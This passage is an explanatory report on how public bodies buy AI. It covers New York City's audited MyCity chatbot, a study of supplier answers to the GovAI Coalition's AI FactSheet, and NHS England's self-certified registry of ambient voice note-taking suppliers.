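# Procurement requirements, certifications and standards for AI bought by public bodies

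## How public bodies buy AI and where conditions can be set

Public procurement is how governments buy goods and services, from school buses to software, from outside suppliers. It amounts to about 13% of gross domestic product in the countries of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, according to the OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*. Governments get most of their artificial intelligence this way. In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 officials in seven American cities and found that five of the cities could not develop AI themselves.

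A public body can set conditions on what an AI system must do, who may supply it, what the supplier must disclose and when payments stop. How much effect a condition has depends on where in the buying process it comes. New York City's chatbot for residents, which ran from September 2023 until early 2026, illustrates this well because the city's auditors and two newsrooms documented it in detail.

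### From the need to the exit

A department first decides what problem it wants to solve and whether to build a system, buy one or do neither. It has no supplier to bind yet, but the requirements it writes at this stage limit what anyone can later sell it. For a chatbot, these include the topics it should cover and the uses that are forbidden. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a paper on AI in public space, recommends that contracts list forbidden uses, such as using the public's data for unrelated commercial purposes.

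Some cities can build their own AI systems. Staff in Kamloops, Canada, built a chatbot, and the city is now looking at whether it could sell it to other municipalities, Landry (2026) reported in *Kamloops city staff build their own AI chatbot*. New York also planned to use its own staff for MyCity, the web portal that housed its chatbot, but it had too few and ended up with about 50 suppliers, more than 120 agreements and a bill above $100 million for the whole portal. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) records that a consultant had recommended a ready-made product. The technology office told the auditors it had compared building with buying, but it never produced the comparison.

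The next stage is market research, through demonstrations, price enquiries and questionnaires. Suppliers usually don't have to answer questions at this stage, and those that decline risk losing only the buyer's interest. Officials told Johnson and colleagues that suppliers did not disclose basic facts unless asked. One team bought a chatbot service without considering hallucination, the tendency of large language models (LLMs, the text-trained systems behind chatbots) to produce fluent but false statements.

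A public body can use the tender to make its wishes binding. For a chatbot, the specification might name the official sources it must answer from, the languages it must handle, what it must do when it has no answer, and the share of correct replies it must reach on test questions the city has written and withheld. A buyer can reject a bid that misses a mandatory requirement. In practice, buyers often don't specify how the product should behave. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) describes purchases in which the supplier decides how the system should act towards its users. The cities that Johnson and colleagues studied mostly applied their usual software criteria, such as security, ease of use and fit with existing systems. Those criteria are based on the assumption that a program does what its makers intended, which is a poor assumption for an LLM.

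Selection criteria concern the bidder: its finances, its references, its certificates. A supplier that fails one is out, however good its chatbot, so a badly chosen criterion at this stage can remove the best product. (EU law softens the effect by obliging a buyer that asks for a certificate to accept an equivalent one.)

Award criteria are scored with points. In one city, ten employees each scored every bid from 1 to 15 on headings such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to pick three suppliers for a live demonstration. Under this system, a weakness lowers a bid's score but does not disqualify it, so a supplier can make up for poor accuracy with a low price. If the city needs a chatbot to reach a certain accuracy, it needs to set that minimum in the specification, because giving accuracy more weight in the scoring will not guarantee it.

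Only the contract creates duties that the buyer can enforce by withholding payment, claiming damages or ending the deal. For the chatbot, the contract is where the buyer can set an acceptance test, a ban on training models with residents' questions, a deadline for reporting incidents, and a requirement that whichever company runs the underlying model is bound by the same terms. The US government has written its own clause for language models, but ordinary contracts contain few such terms. Kim and Kesari, in the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026), analysed thousands of state AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. They classed 77% of the provisions as standard boilerplate, 5.3% as transparency, and 2.4% as fairness and accountability combined. One well-drafted audit clause may protect the buyer more than twenty vague ones,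 so these shares are better evidence that such terms are neglected than of how much protection any one contract gives.

Contract terms are harder to draft before a city has used the system. Several cities interviewed had to sign before they could try the system because it was behind the supplier's paywall, and some officials regretted their terms only after harm had surfaced. One city that was struggling to reach its supplier discovered that its contract allowed five support calls.

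A contract clause also works only if somebody invokes it. New York paid one consultancy $2.5 million under four contracts for planning work on MyCity, including a roadmap, project plans and cost estimates. The auditors repeatedly asked for these documents and saw no evidence that the firm had delivered them. The technology office replied that it had wanted only a scan of the existing state and a high-level roadmap, but the auditors pointed out that the scope of services in the contracts included more.

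The office and the auditors also disagreed about how to measure the chatbot's performance. The office consistently reported weekly accuracy above 95%. The auditors recalculated the August 2025 figures using the number of questions users had asked as the denominator, instead of the office's count of recorded prompts, and got between 84.8% and 92.7%. User ratings were also disputed. In July and August 2025, users asked more than 2,200 questions but left only 70 ratings, 50 of them negative. The auditors reported 71% dissatisfaction, while the office reported about 2.25%, which is roughly 50 divided by 2,200. Neither figure is a good measure of satisfaction, because the office's method counts unrated answers as approval and the auditors' relies on the roughly 3% of answers that were rated. A contract clause requiring "95% accuracy" would not have settled the accuracy dispute unless it also specified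 which questions count, who marks the answers and what denominator to use.

The auditors learned more from their own trials. They asked about business rubbish disposal twice and got a refusal the first time and a detailed answer the second. A clumsy question about summer camps got a useless reply until they changed the word order. Typing "NYC" instead of "nyc" could also make a reply useful. People who write English as a second language would encounter this fault more often than others, and an acceptance test that used only well-written questions would miss it.

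A buyer can drop a failed supplier at renewal if it is able to switch away from the product. Officials in the interviews said they struggled to turn off AI features built deep into office software they needed. *The urban right to AI* recommends periodic reviews and agreed triggers for shutting a system down. In New York, reporters found the city's chatbot telling businesses they could take a cut of workers' tips and landlords that they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, as The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts. The city improved some answers, added disclaimers and kept the chatbot running. A new mayor looking for savings singled it out in January 2026, and it was gone by 4 February. Building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. Press coverage and a budget gap led to the shutdown, and nothing in the public account suggests that a contract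 condition played a part.

### Purchases without a tender

Johnson and colleagues conclude, from interviews rather than a count of purchases, that cities most often acquire AI outside a formal tender. Officials use purchasing cards to buy subscriptions too cheap to require competitive bidding. They also accept donations or join contracts that other governments have already negotiated. One city's generative AI pilot cost $5. In another city, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its maker. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of supplier-controlled warning systems, lists the same routes.

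Rules that use price to judge risk work badly for software that costs almost nothing. Three of the seven cities had therefore set up a separate AI review, which can cover free tools as well as expensive ones. Joining another government's contract saves work, but the Federation of American Scientists warns that it can lock many jurisdictions into the same bad terms.

### Whose word the buyer takes

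Many conditions rely on someone's assurance that a supplier meets them, and it matters who gives that assurance. A standard is a published, agreed set of requirements or methods. Certification, as ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) defines it, is written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates, so when a supplier advertises an "ISO certificate", another organisation has issued it against an ISO standard.

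Accreditation is the check on the certifier. IAF's *Self-Certification Is Not a Real Thing* (2017), an article published by the International Accreditation Forum, explains the routine: accreditors go through a certifier's records on the competence and impartiality of its auditors, and accompany some of those auditors on visits. It is optional. ISO cautions that a certifier without accreditation is not necessarily disreputable, while the article calls such certificates questionable, as one might expect from the accreditors' own association. A buyer can look up accredited certificates in a database called CertSearch or ask the certifier directly. (The forum closed on 1 January 2026, and a body called Global Accreditation Cooperation has taken over its role.)

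Self-certification is a supplier's own statement that it meets a requirement. The IAF article rejects this term in favour of "self-declare", because no independent party has checked the claim. Public buyers still use self-certification because it is quick and cheap. They can give the statement some legal force by including it in the contract, so that a false statement is a breach.

Assurance also varies in what it covers. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard that defines these terms, allows the object to be a product, a process, a person or an organisation, among other things. A condition on the supplier might require insurance or a record of similar work. A condition on its processes might cover how it tests new versions and handles complaints, which are subjects of management-system standards. A condition on the product concerns the chatbot's answers. A buyer who knows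 that one of these conditions is met still knows fairly little about the others. A company that handles complaints very well can still sell a chatbot that gets the minimum wage wrong, as New York's did.

The difficulty in certifying AI products is finding a standard to check them against. Johnson and colleagues found no standard test sets for public-sector uses, so suppliers reported results on their own data and buyers could not compare the results. A city does not have to wait for a standard, though. ISO's *Conformity assessment* lists contracts among the sources of requirements that an outside body can check, so a city could write its own test questions and pay a laboratory to run them.

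### Why small buyers know least

The supplier knows much more than the buyer about the quality of the product. Some of this information asymmetry comes from secrecy. Suppliers in the interviews cited intellectual property when they refused to complete questionnaires, and cities failed to get accuracy figures broken down by demographic group. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) describes an older study in which Brauneis and Goodman sent open-records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction could supply the algorithm along with details of its development.

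Disclosure closes only part of the gap, because buyers also have to understand what suppliers disclose. A privacy specialist in a large city described asking suppliers for a statistical measure of fit and not knowing whether the reported value was good. Sanchez-Graells, in *Procuring AI without understanding it. Way to go?*, quotes a finding by the DRCF, a forum of British regulators, that suppliers can present the measures that make a system look good and leave out the rest. Some suppliers had complained that their competitors won contracts that way. If buyers cannot tell the difference, a supplier that reports an honest 88% can lose to one that reports a misleading 97%.

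These problems affect small public bodies most. They have fewer specialists, so they rely more on sales representatives to teach them about AI. In the interviews, employees of smaller cities were also less likely to know about the peer networks and free templates that might have helped. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the problem as especially acute for under-resourced local governments. The direct evidence is thin, since only three of the 19 interviewees worked in cities of under 200,000 people. The researchers acknowledge that their sample leans towards large cities, so the findings probably understate the problems.

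There is a simple way to write down what the missing knowledge costs. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, treat unmeasured AI risk as a market failure and value an AI investment as

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the spread of possible outcomes and λ is the buyer's dislike of uncertainty. A trustworthy test narrows σ, so a cautious buyer gains from it even when the chatbot itself stays the same. But E(X) holds only the buyer's own returns unless someone adds the harm to others. The waiter who loses tips because an employer believed the chatbot appears nowhere in the sum. A public buyer has to put that harm in deliberately, and a contract condition is one way to do it.

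### The case for governing by purchase, and the doubts

Mulligan and Bamberger argue that purchases matter because whoever designs a machine-learning system decides what it optimises, what it predicts, which data it learns from and how people work with its output, and in government those decisions are policy. Their leading example is COMPAS, risk-assessment software that Wisconsin courts used in sentencing. A defendant's challenge reached the state's supreme court, but no court established how the software took gender into account. The evidence suggests that the state had left that choice to the supplier. The same issue arises on a smaller scale with chatbots. If a chatbot guesses when it could say "ask the licensing office", someone, quite possibly a software company, has decided that residents should bear the risk of error.

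The more familiar argument for setting conditions through procurement is that governments have buying power. Ben Dor and Coglianese (2021), in *Procurement as AI Governance*, describe procurement as "soft law" in which suppliers adapt to what governments ask for, and better practice may then spread through the industry. The World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement Guidelines* express the same hope. A single town has little influence over suppliers, but Sharma and Adler (2024), in *The Power of the Collective Purse*, argue that localities have more when they act together. Governments can also change their contracts without passing a new AI law, which the Federation of American Scientists considers a main advantage of procurement where legislation is hard to pass.

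The figure of 13% of GDP covers everything governments buy, so it supports this less than it seems to. A government's bargaining power depends on its share of a particular supplier's sales, which may be large for a maker of municipal chatbots and tiny for the company that provides the underlying language model. According to the interviews, many suppliers refused even simple requests, and purchases often went ahead anyway. One official did reject a supplier for calling its performance data proprietary, which she could do because her city required approval by an AI review.

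American purchasing law protects price, fair bidding and competition. In general, only a losing bidder can challenge a decision, and federal agencies' duty to consult the public on new rules does not cover contracts. Mulligan and Bamberger therefore want agencies to drop the "procurement mindset" and treat the adoption of AI systems as policymaking, with published reasons, public participation and shared teams of technical experts. Enthusiasts for procurement tend to skip this conclusion. Better tender documents would provide some of what Mulligan and Bamberger want, but they would give residents no say.

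In *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence*, Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at the University of Bristol, calls the British approach "regulation by contract" and a "regulatory hallucination", a plausible answer that is confidently wrong. His *Guaranteeing public sector adoption of trustworthy AI* calls for mandatory requirements instead of reliance on industry-led standards. Regulation by contract makes each buyer do the regulator's job, so his objection is strong where the buyer is poorly equipped to do it. The objection is weaker against conditions that take no expertise to apply, such as a compulsory clause or a test that someone else runs.

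Compulsory certificates also burden small suppliers most, because the price of an audit does not fall in proportion to the size of the firm. This market has many small suppliers. Of the nine supplier representatives whom Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed, eight worked for firms of 50 people or fewer, including one single-person firm. A condition that drives such firms out leaves the buyer with less choice and more dependent on the remaining suppliers. Purchasing conditions also do not cover private use, so if a landlord licenses a chatbot that the city rejected, only general law can address it.

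### Safer systems and trusted systems

A condition can succeed by making a system safer, meaning that in use the system gives fewer wrong or harmful answers, or leaks less information, than it would have without the condition. It can also succeed by leading residents and officials to trust the system more. These effects are easy to confuse. Residents might trust a system more because the city's website displays a certificate, even if the system's answers haven't changed. An acceptance test might remove hundreds of errors without any resident hearing of it.

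More trust in a system is an improvement only if the system deserves it. New York's disclaimers did not fix the chatbot, but a business owner who read them and checked with the city was better off than one who believed what the chatbot said about tips. Judging a condition therefore requires counting errors with and without it, and separately measuring how far people rely on the system. New York had a disputed accuracy rate and 70 user ratings, which is not enough to do either.

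## The GovAI Coalition's questionnaire for AI suppliers

The GovAI Coalition is an association of mostly American state and local governments that writes shared documents for buying and managing AI. Its best-known document is the AI FactSheet, a questionnaire for suppliers to complete before a public body buys their product. It is a weak purchasing condition because answering is largely voluntary and the coalition has set no pass mark. But it costs a city almost nothing to use, and researchers have studied the completed sheets closely enough to show what suppliers disclose on request.

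### How the coalition began

In 2023, staff in San José, California, asked companies how their products handled privacy and data, and the companies were reluctant to answer. Officials elsewhere had the same trouble. About 50 agencies attended the GovAI Coalition's first meeting in early November 2023, and the coalition published its first templates on 13 March 2024, according to *Government AI Coalition*, a page on its history. By then it had more than 150 member agencies, according to a Carnegie Endowment article (2024) co-written by someone who worked on AI for San José.

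Suppliers have more reason to answer a questionnaire if hundreds of cities send the same one, because they risk more sales by ignoring it and can reuse their answers. The GovAI Coalition (2025) counted more than 850 public agencies as members in August 2025. The public list in the coalition's *Join the Coalition* includes New York and Los Angeles, as well as a cemetery district and a mosquito control district. Agencies join by filling in a registration form, so membership is poor evidence of how many use the FactSheet. Kuehnert and colleagues put that number at more than 300 public bodies. Macasero's *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role* reports that San José is turning the coalition into an independent nonprofit with a $150,000 grant from the Packard Foundation.

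The coalition also publishes a Vendor Agreement, a set of contract clauses that require the supplier to plan for AI incidents, fix them, and give the buyer a way to monitor and audit the system. A city can use either document without the other. A city that uses only the FactSheet should attach the completed sheet to the contract, because otherwise the answers will not bind the supplier.

### The questions

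The FactSheet's best-known forerunner in AI research is the model card, a short document that developers publish with a machine-learning model to explain what it is for, how well it performs and where it fails. IBM researchers proposed factsheets for AI services in 2019 and described them as suppliers' declarations of conformity. The coalition adapted the idea for government buyers and, in its guide, compares the result to the "nutrition facts" on food packaging.

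Kuehnert and colleagues count 23 open questions, while the version in the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* has 22, besides the names of the supplier and the system. Most concern the product. Suppliers describe its purpose, the type of model, and the training and test data. They also describe how they measure performance, the product's current performance, its biases, and the conditions under which it works well or badly. They list the data-protection frameworks they follow and the certificates they hold. The remaining questions form a short impact assessment, covering how the supplier monitors the system, whether a person can overrule it, whether anyone has studied its accuracy or bias and will share the results, how an agency can report problems, and whether people with disabilities can use it.

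Several questions suit language tools well. The question about poor conditions mentions hallucinations, and the one about monitoring mentions poor translations. Another covers updates, including whether the customer can stay on the old version, which matters because a chatbot's answers can change when its maker replaces the underlying model. But no question covers performance in each language, so a supplier could answer every question about a translation tool without revealing that it handles Vietnamese far worse than Spanish.

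Many boxes also contain several questions. The one on training data has four: how the supplier trained the system, what data it used, how often it adds data, and whether it obtained and licensed all of the data legally. A supplier can answer only the easiest question and still appear to have completed the box. The State Bar of California's *Vendor AI FactSheet* (2026), a separate form, begins with tick-boxes instead. Suppliers mark whether they use AI in the product, in internal work that involves the State Bar's data, in other internal work, or nowhere. These answers are less detailed, but the question is harder to avoid.

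### How the coalition collects and publishes the answers

Suppliers submit their answers to a registry, with a separate entry for each AI system. To join, they sign a pledge to complete the FactSheet and keep it up to date, according to the GovAI Coalition's intake form. The coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, another version of the questionnaire, warns suppliers that their answers "may be made publicly available". The coalition's early plans also included an agency-only view where governments could report which products they had used and review them. By August 2025 the coalition had more than 50 FactSheets and a trial version of the registry platform.

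It is not entirely clear how voluntary it is to submit a sheet. The coalition's website only encourages suppliers to do so, but Kuehnert and colleagues report that in practice suppliers must now complete one to join the coalition or sell to its members. The requirement for sales can't apply to every member, because Johnson and colleagues found that most of the cities they interviewed planned to pick only the questions and clauses they considered most important.

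The coalition's reviewers mainly check that a sheet is complete, and leave its accuracy and technical quality for each government to judge. Hundreds of governments therefore share the work of writing the questions, but each has to interpret the answers alone, which is the part small towns are worst at. Having one expert read each sheet for all members would probably help small towns more than adding questions.

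### What suppliers wrote

In April 2026, Kuehnert and colleagues published the first systematic study of completed FactSheets. They analysed 39 sheets that suppliers had submitted by October 2025, including some that were not public. They also interviewed 19 people, nine from suppliers and ten from public bodies, for 60 to 90 minutes each.

The researchers scored the sheets using a rubric from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit that works on digital rights. Its scale runs from 1 (little or no relevant information) through 2 (partial information) to 3 (substantive information). They matched each of four rubric headings to the FactSheet questions most likely to elicit the relevant information, so a supplier did not lose marks for leaving it out of an unrelated answer. Two of the researchers scored every sheet independently, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

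Suppliers did best on intended use and its limits, where 16 of the 39 sheets scored 3, the top score. Many explained clearly what a product was for, such as processing permits or spotting run-down buildings. On training data, 22 sheets scored 1, ten scored 2 and seven scored 3. On performance, 21 sheets gave no results and none scored 3. Most suppliers also scored 1 on governance, meaning how the company manages its AI responsibly. Some left those boxes blank, gave broken links or wrote that the work was "in progress".

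The examples that Kuehnert and colleagues give for each score show how wide the range was:

| Score | Training data | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Object detection for cities: data "collected with proprietary methods" | Staff chatbot: "high accuracy", from internal tests and customer feedback |
| 2 | Chatbot for residents: web pages that its government customers had already published | Another staff chatbot: precision of 79.5%, with a target of 90% and no account of the method |
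| 3 | Writing assistant: a random sample of text from free personal accounts, with identifying details removed | No supplier |

The supplier that reported 79.5% gave buyers something to work with, but a buyer without a specialist might well prefer the rival's "high accuracy".

Of the 21 sheets without results, 18 named a measure but gave no number for it. Some named the standard measures for language tools. One is BLEU, which scores a machine translation by how closely its wording matches a human translation. Another is the word error rate, used for transcription:

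WER = (S + D + I) / N

N is the number of words the speakers said, and S, D and I count the words that the software got wrong, left out or added. A supplier that writes only "we measure word error rate" does not tell the buyer how good the transcripts are.

Buyers also need to know what data a score is based on. Kuehnert and colleagues follow other researchers in treating an evaluation as a measure plus a set of test data, but suppliers usually described their data only as "internal" or "proprietary". One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A buyer can't tell from this whether the questions were easy or whether the supplier had tuned the product on them. No supplier reported results on a public dataset. For a town buying a transcription tool, a useful answer would be something like "a 9% word error rate on 30 hours of council meetings from four towns, and 17% for speakers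 with strong accents".

Some suppliers answered the performance question with business benefits. One claimed a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". The time saved may interest a buyer, but a tool can write a report quickly and still get the facts wrong. Others wrote advertising copy, promising to "revolutionize government operations" or provide "always-available, tireless, and patient support".

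These scores reflect how much suppliers disclosed, not whether it was true. A supplier that made up a detailed test could have scored 3, because the researchers did not try out the products. The rubric was also not designed for the FactSheet, and another team might have matched its headings to the questions differently. Still, more than half of the sheets contained no performance results, and that finding hardly depends on the scoring. These suppliers had chosen to deal with a coalition that promotes transparency, so suppliers that stayed away probably disclose even less, though nobody has checked.

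### Why suppliers say so little

Suppliers told the researchers that they treat anything they send to a government as public, because anyone, including a competitor, can request an agency's documents under public-records laws. "Everything's FOIAed", one supplier said, referring to the Freedom of Information Act. Another did not want to describe the company's methods because "that's our edge". Suppliers worried in particular about revealing the instructions they give a language model and how they adapt it to a task. Legal risk also makes suppliers less candid, especially small firms without lawyers, because a written admission that a product is biased could turn up later in a lawsuit.

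Many suppliers also don't know the answers. They build their products on a language model from another company, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and that company does not tell them what data it used. Several interviewees suggested adding ready-made answers for the common models, since "everyone is using GPT". This seems sensible, because the coalition could question the model's maker once, with the leverage of several hundred governments, instead of having dozens of small firms write that they don't know.

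Finally, suppliers have a commercial reason to praise their products in their answers. The registry works as a public catalogue, and a supplier's sheet may be the first thing a potential customer reads about its product. One supplier wanted to "maximize the eyeballs". Some buyers also don't want technical detail. A finance specialist in a city of just over 20,000 people said they cared only about how the product solved the problem, not about the programming.

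These reasons explain the gaps in suppliers' answers about training data better than the gaps in their answers about performance. An error rate doesn't reveal how a product works, and a firm that builds a chatbot on someone else's model can still count the chatbot's wrong answers. Yet no supplier got the top score on performance, while seven did on training data. Perhaps many suppliers had not tested their products properly, or had tested them and disliked the results. A rival could also quote a published error rate in a sales pitch, so each supplier has a reason to wait for others to publish first. Buyers could mostly remove that reason by requiring the figure from every bidder.

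### Whether the sheet starts a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that the FactSheet works badly as an evaluation but can work well as the start of a conversation, in which a supplier discloses more as it comes to trust the buyer. A privacy specialist in a city of more than 750,000 people described a supplier that "felt safe in the relationship", knew the questions were not a trap, and gave an imperfect answer that the two sides could then work on together. Even an uninformative answer can prompt a useful question. One supplier wrote that its results "totally depend on the use case", and a buyer could reply by describing its own use case and asking for results on it.

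Interviews that Johnson and colleagues conducted between December 2023 and June 2024 can be used to test this argument. A supplier of autonomous drones told one city about the limits of its technology, and the city changed its rules to keep the drones out of settings where they were inaccurate. That conversation plausibly made the system safer. The case of the chatbot team that never thought about hallucination also supports using the FactSheet, because the form mentions hallucination by name. A list of questions helps people who don't know what to ask, even if the first answers are poor.

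But the officials described many more cases of suppliers refusing to cooperate. Some would not say whether their training data contained copyrighted material, or whether they would train their models on the city's data. Others refused to change their contract terms. The outcome depended on whether the official could stop the purchase. The official who rejected a supplier over "proprietary" performance data had that power, but in other cities the reviewers could only advise.

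The conversation with a supplier seems to work when the buyer knows what to ask next and can reject the supplier. The FactSheet helps a little with knowing what to ask, but it doesn't help the buyer reject a supplier. A city can address that itself by stating in the specification that it will reject any bid without test results. Knowing what to ask is harder for a small public body. The privacy specialist who described a good experience worked for a large city, while the finance specialist in the small city didn't want the technical details. Officials who can't judge the answers often rely on certificates instead, including ISO ones.

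Johnson and colleagues finished their interviews only three months after the coalition published the FactSheet, so many of the refusals may date from before a city could point to hundreds of others asking the same questions. The sheets that Kuehnert and colleagues read are more recent but still contain little detail. The two studies also share three authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be. Kuehnert's team volunteered in the coalition and worked with its leaders, which helped them get access and may have made them read more charitably. They were still willing to give unwelcome advice. The coalition has considered a quality badge for suppliers, and they recommended against awarding one on the basis of FactSheets alone.

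A larger problem is that neither study measured harm, such as wrong answers given to residents, or compared cities that use the FactSheet with cities that don't. The claim about conversations is based on what people remembered in interviews. Nobody has published a count of how often a FactSheet led to a follow-up question, or how often the reply changed a purchase. Cities could easily record both. Comparing harm would be harder, because cities that use the FactSheet probably also have privacy staff and AI reviews, which might reduce harm on their own.

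In the meantime, Kuehnert and colleagues advise governments to combine the sheet with independent audits, pilots and tests. For testing translation products, the coalition already has about 26,900 terms paired with translations, contributed by nine agencies and covering 15 languages. A town could run a few hundred of the terms through a product and have bilingual staff look at the mistakes. Suppliers can also see the pairs and could tune their products to them, so the town should add some sentences of its own.

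### Purchases where nobody sends the form

A supplier will normally complete a FactSheet for a city only if someone there asks for one. Cities usually ask during a tender, but most of their AI purchases don't go through one. An employee who buys a cheap subscription with a city card accepts the supplier's standard terms, and in some cities the IT department finds out later, if at all. One official told Johnson and colleagues that the city had never bought anything related to AI, while the official's coworkers knew that it had.

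Suppliers sometimes add AI features to software that a city uses under an existing contract, so there is no new purchase during which to ask about them. One city stopped paying for Zoom, the video-meeting service, because it was uncomfortable with the AI note-taker.

The public registry could help with small purchases. An employee about to spend $20 a month on a transcription tool has little hope of getting a large company to answer 23 questions, but could look up a published sheet in a few minutes. The registry has only a few dozen products, however, so most such searches will fail.

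The coalition also makes it easier to take the shortcut of joining another government's contract. Its members have submitted more than 100 of these cooperative purchasing contracts. But Johnson and colleagues found that cities joining such a contract often didn't renegotiate it to add AI terms. A town joining one should ask the first city for the completed FactSheet and for whatever the city has learned about the product since.

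A few cities have closed the gaps. One centrally reviews every arrangement with a company, including donations, because even a gift comes with a contract and a description of the work. Another built its AI review into the online system that staff already use for purchases, and an analyst there was "pretty confident" that it would catch any AI system. Most of the seven cities had nothing so centralised. Such reviews can be quick. One reviewer sorts requests by risk, and employees can get low-risk tools approved by the next day.

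## England's self-certified list of AI note-taking suppliers

The National Health Service (NHS) in England asks more of AI suppliers than the GovAI Coalition does, at least for one kind of product. Since January 2026, its national body, NHS England, has kept a public list of companies that sell ambient voice technology, AI that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical notes. Companies self-certify to join the list by submitting a fixed set of documents and signing a declaration about what their product can do. The buyers are hospitals and GP (family doctor) practices. Most practices are unlikely to employ anyone who can judge an AI product, and a mistake that nobody corrects becomes part of a patient's medical record.

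### From guidance to a list

NHS England published the first version of its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (2025) on 27 April 2025. The UK government presented it as encouragement to use the tools in hospitals and surgeries. Buyers had to appoint a clinical safety officer, write a safety file and assess the risks to patients' data, according to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025). Suppliers had to consider whether their product was legally a medical device. Sinclair McAusland's *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*, written for the law firm Burges Salmon, explained that the guidance followed the position of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK. The MHRA considered a note-taker a medical device if it produced summaries for a medical purpose.

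In June 2025, Alec Price-Forbes, NHS England's chief clinical information officer, wrote to NHS bodies advising caution about unregulated AI note-taking products. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, then advised GPs to pause their use of the technology unless they had done the data protection and safety checks, according to Digital Health's *NHS England launches supplier registry for AI scribing tech*. This was awkward for small practices, which had to find out which products complied mostly by asking companies that wanted to sell to them.

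NHS England responded by collecting the paperwork once for everybody. It invited applications in October 2025 and published the list in mid-January 2026. The list then had 19 suppliers, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes*. By 8 October 2026, NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* had 30, including Microsoft and Dentistry Dashboard.

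NHS England says it endorses none of the suppliers and that being listed gives no advantage in later tenders. Listing becomes a selection criterion only if a hospital or practice writes it into its own tender. But people can easily mistake a list on an NHS website for a list of approved products. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, a statement from the professional body for hospital doctors, calls the list the "NHS-approved" registry.

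### What suppliers send in, and who reads it

NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2026), the notice that reopened applications in February, lists ten items for suppliers to submit. Three are sales information: prices, a product description, and a form showing which patient-record systems the product works with. The supplier also films a demonstration of each capability, at most three minutes long, and answers questions about accuracy, bias and monitoring. The other five items are evidence of benefit, a completed technology assessment, medical device registration, proof that the company monitors its product after sale, and the signed declaration.

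A purchasing team called the National Commercial and Procurement Hub reviews each application within two weeks. It looks for errors and missing documents, comments on the videos, and either admits the supplier or invites it to try again. NHS England calls these "preliminary completion checks". The Hub should notice a missing safety report, but it doesn't have to judge whether the report is convincing.

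The technology assessment is the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC), a standard NHS questionnaire for digital health products. It covers clinical safety, data protection, technical security, data exchange with other systems, and ease of use. The supplier fills it in and attaches supporting certificates, such as Cyber Essentials for basic computer security.

Two clinical safety standards apply whether or not a product is a medical device. One of them, DCB0129, requires the supplier to work out how its product could harm a patient, record each hazard in a log, and argue in a safety case that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level. For example, a note-taker might list cancer as a diagnosis after a patient says "I was worried it might be cancer".

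DCB0160 applies to the buyer, which repeats the same exercise for its own premises and staff. The duplication makes sense because a note-taker that copes with two people in a quiet consulting room may fail in an emergency department where five people are talking. But it is a lot of work for a GP surgery. In the second version of the guidance, NHS England promised templates and suggested that buyers without the right skills ask for help from their integrated care board, the regional body that plans NHS services. NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* still lists example hazard logs as material to come in 2026 and 2027.

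The buyer is also responsible for most of the data protection work. It must write a data protection impact assessment, which sets out what the product records, where the recordings go and what could go wrong. Staff don't need a patient's explicit consent, but they must be open about the recording, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026).

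The supplier can submit case studies or reports from the NHS as evidence of benefit. The notice sets no minimum benefit, study design or maximum error rate, and it does not exclude case studies that the supplier wrote itself. The videos are a weak substitute because most products can handle three minutes of a conversation that their maker has chosen.

| Requirement | Who prepares it | Who judges the content |
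|---|---|---|
| DTAC questionnaire | Supplier | Buyer |
| DCB0129 safety case | Supplier | Buyer |
| DCB0160 safety case | Buyer | Buyer, with help from its care board if it asks |
| Data protection impact assessment | Buyer | Buyer |
| Class I device registration (explicitly required until July 2026) | Supplier, which registers with the MHRA | Buyer |
| Evidence of benefit | Supplier | Buyer |

The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England, can ask whether a hospital introduced a technology safely and trained its staff. These inspections happen after the purchase and assess the hospital's care rather than the product.

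The second version of the guidance told buyers to assess products' medical device status independently and not to rely on "self-declarations from industry suppliers". That is good advice, but it seems inconsistent with having a national list of self-declarations.

### Whether a note-taker is a medical device

NHS England's February notice required every supplier on the list to prove that it held a Class I registration with the MHRA. If NHS England applied that rule, at least 19 suppliers had registered products as medical devices by January. In that case, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) went too far when it reported on 31 August 2026 that none of the 27 AI note-takers in use in the English health service came under medical device regulation.

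The confusion has two causes. First, Class I registration involves much less than it seems to. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) explains that UK law sorts medical devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, and that only devices in class IIa or above need certification from an outside body. A Class I manufacturer declares for itself that its product meets the rules, then registers it. NHS England's notice calls this "class 1 Medical Device Accreditation", which is misleading because no one has accredited the product.

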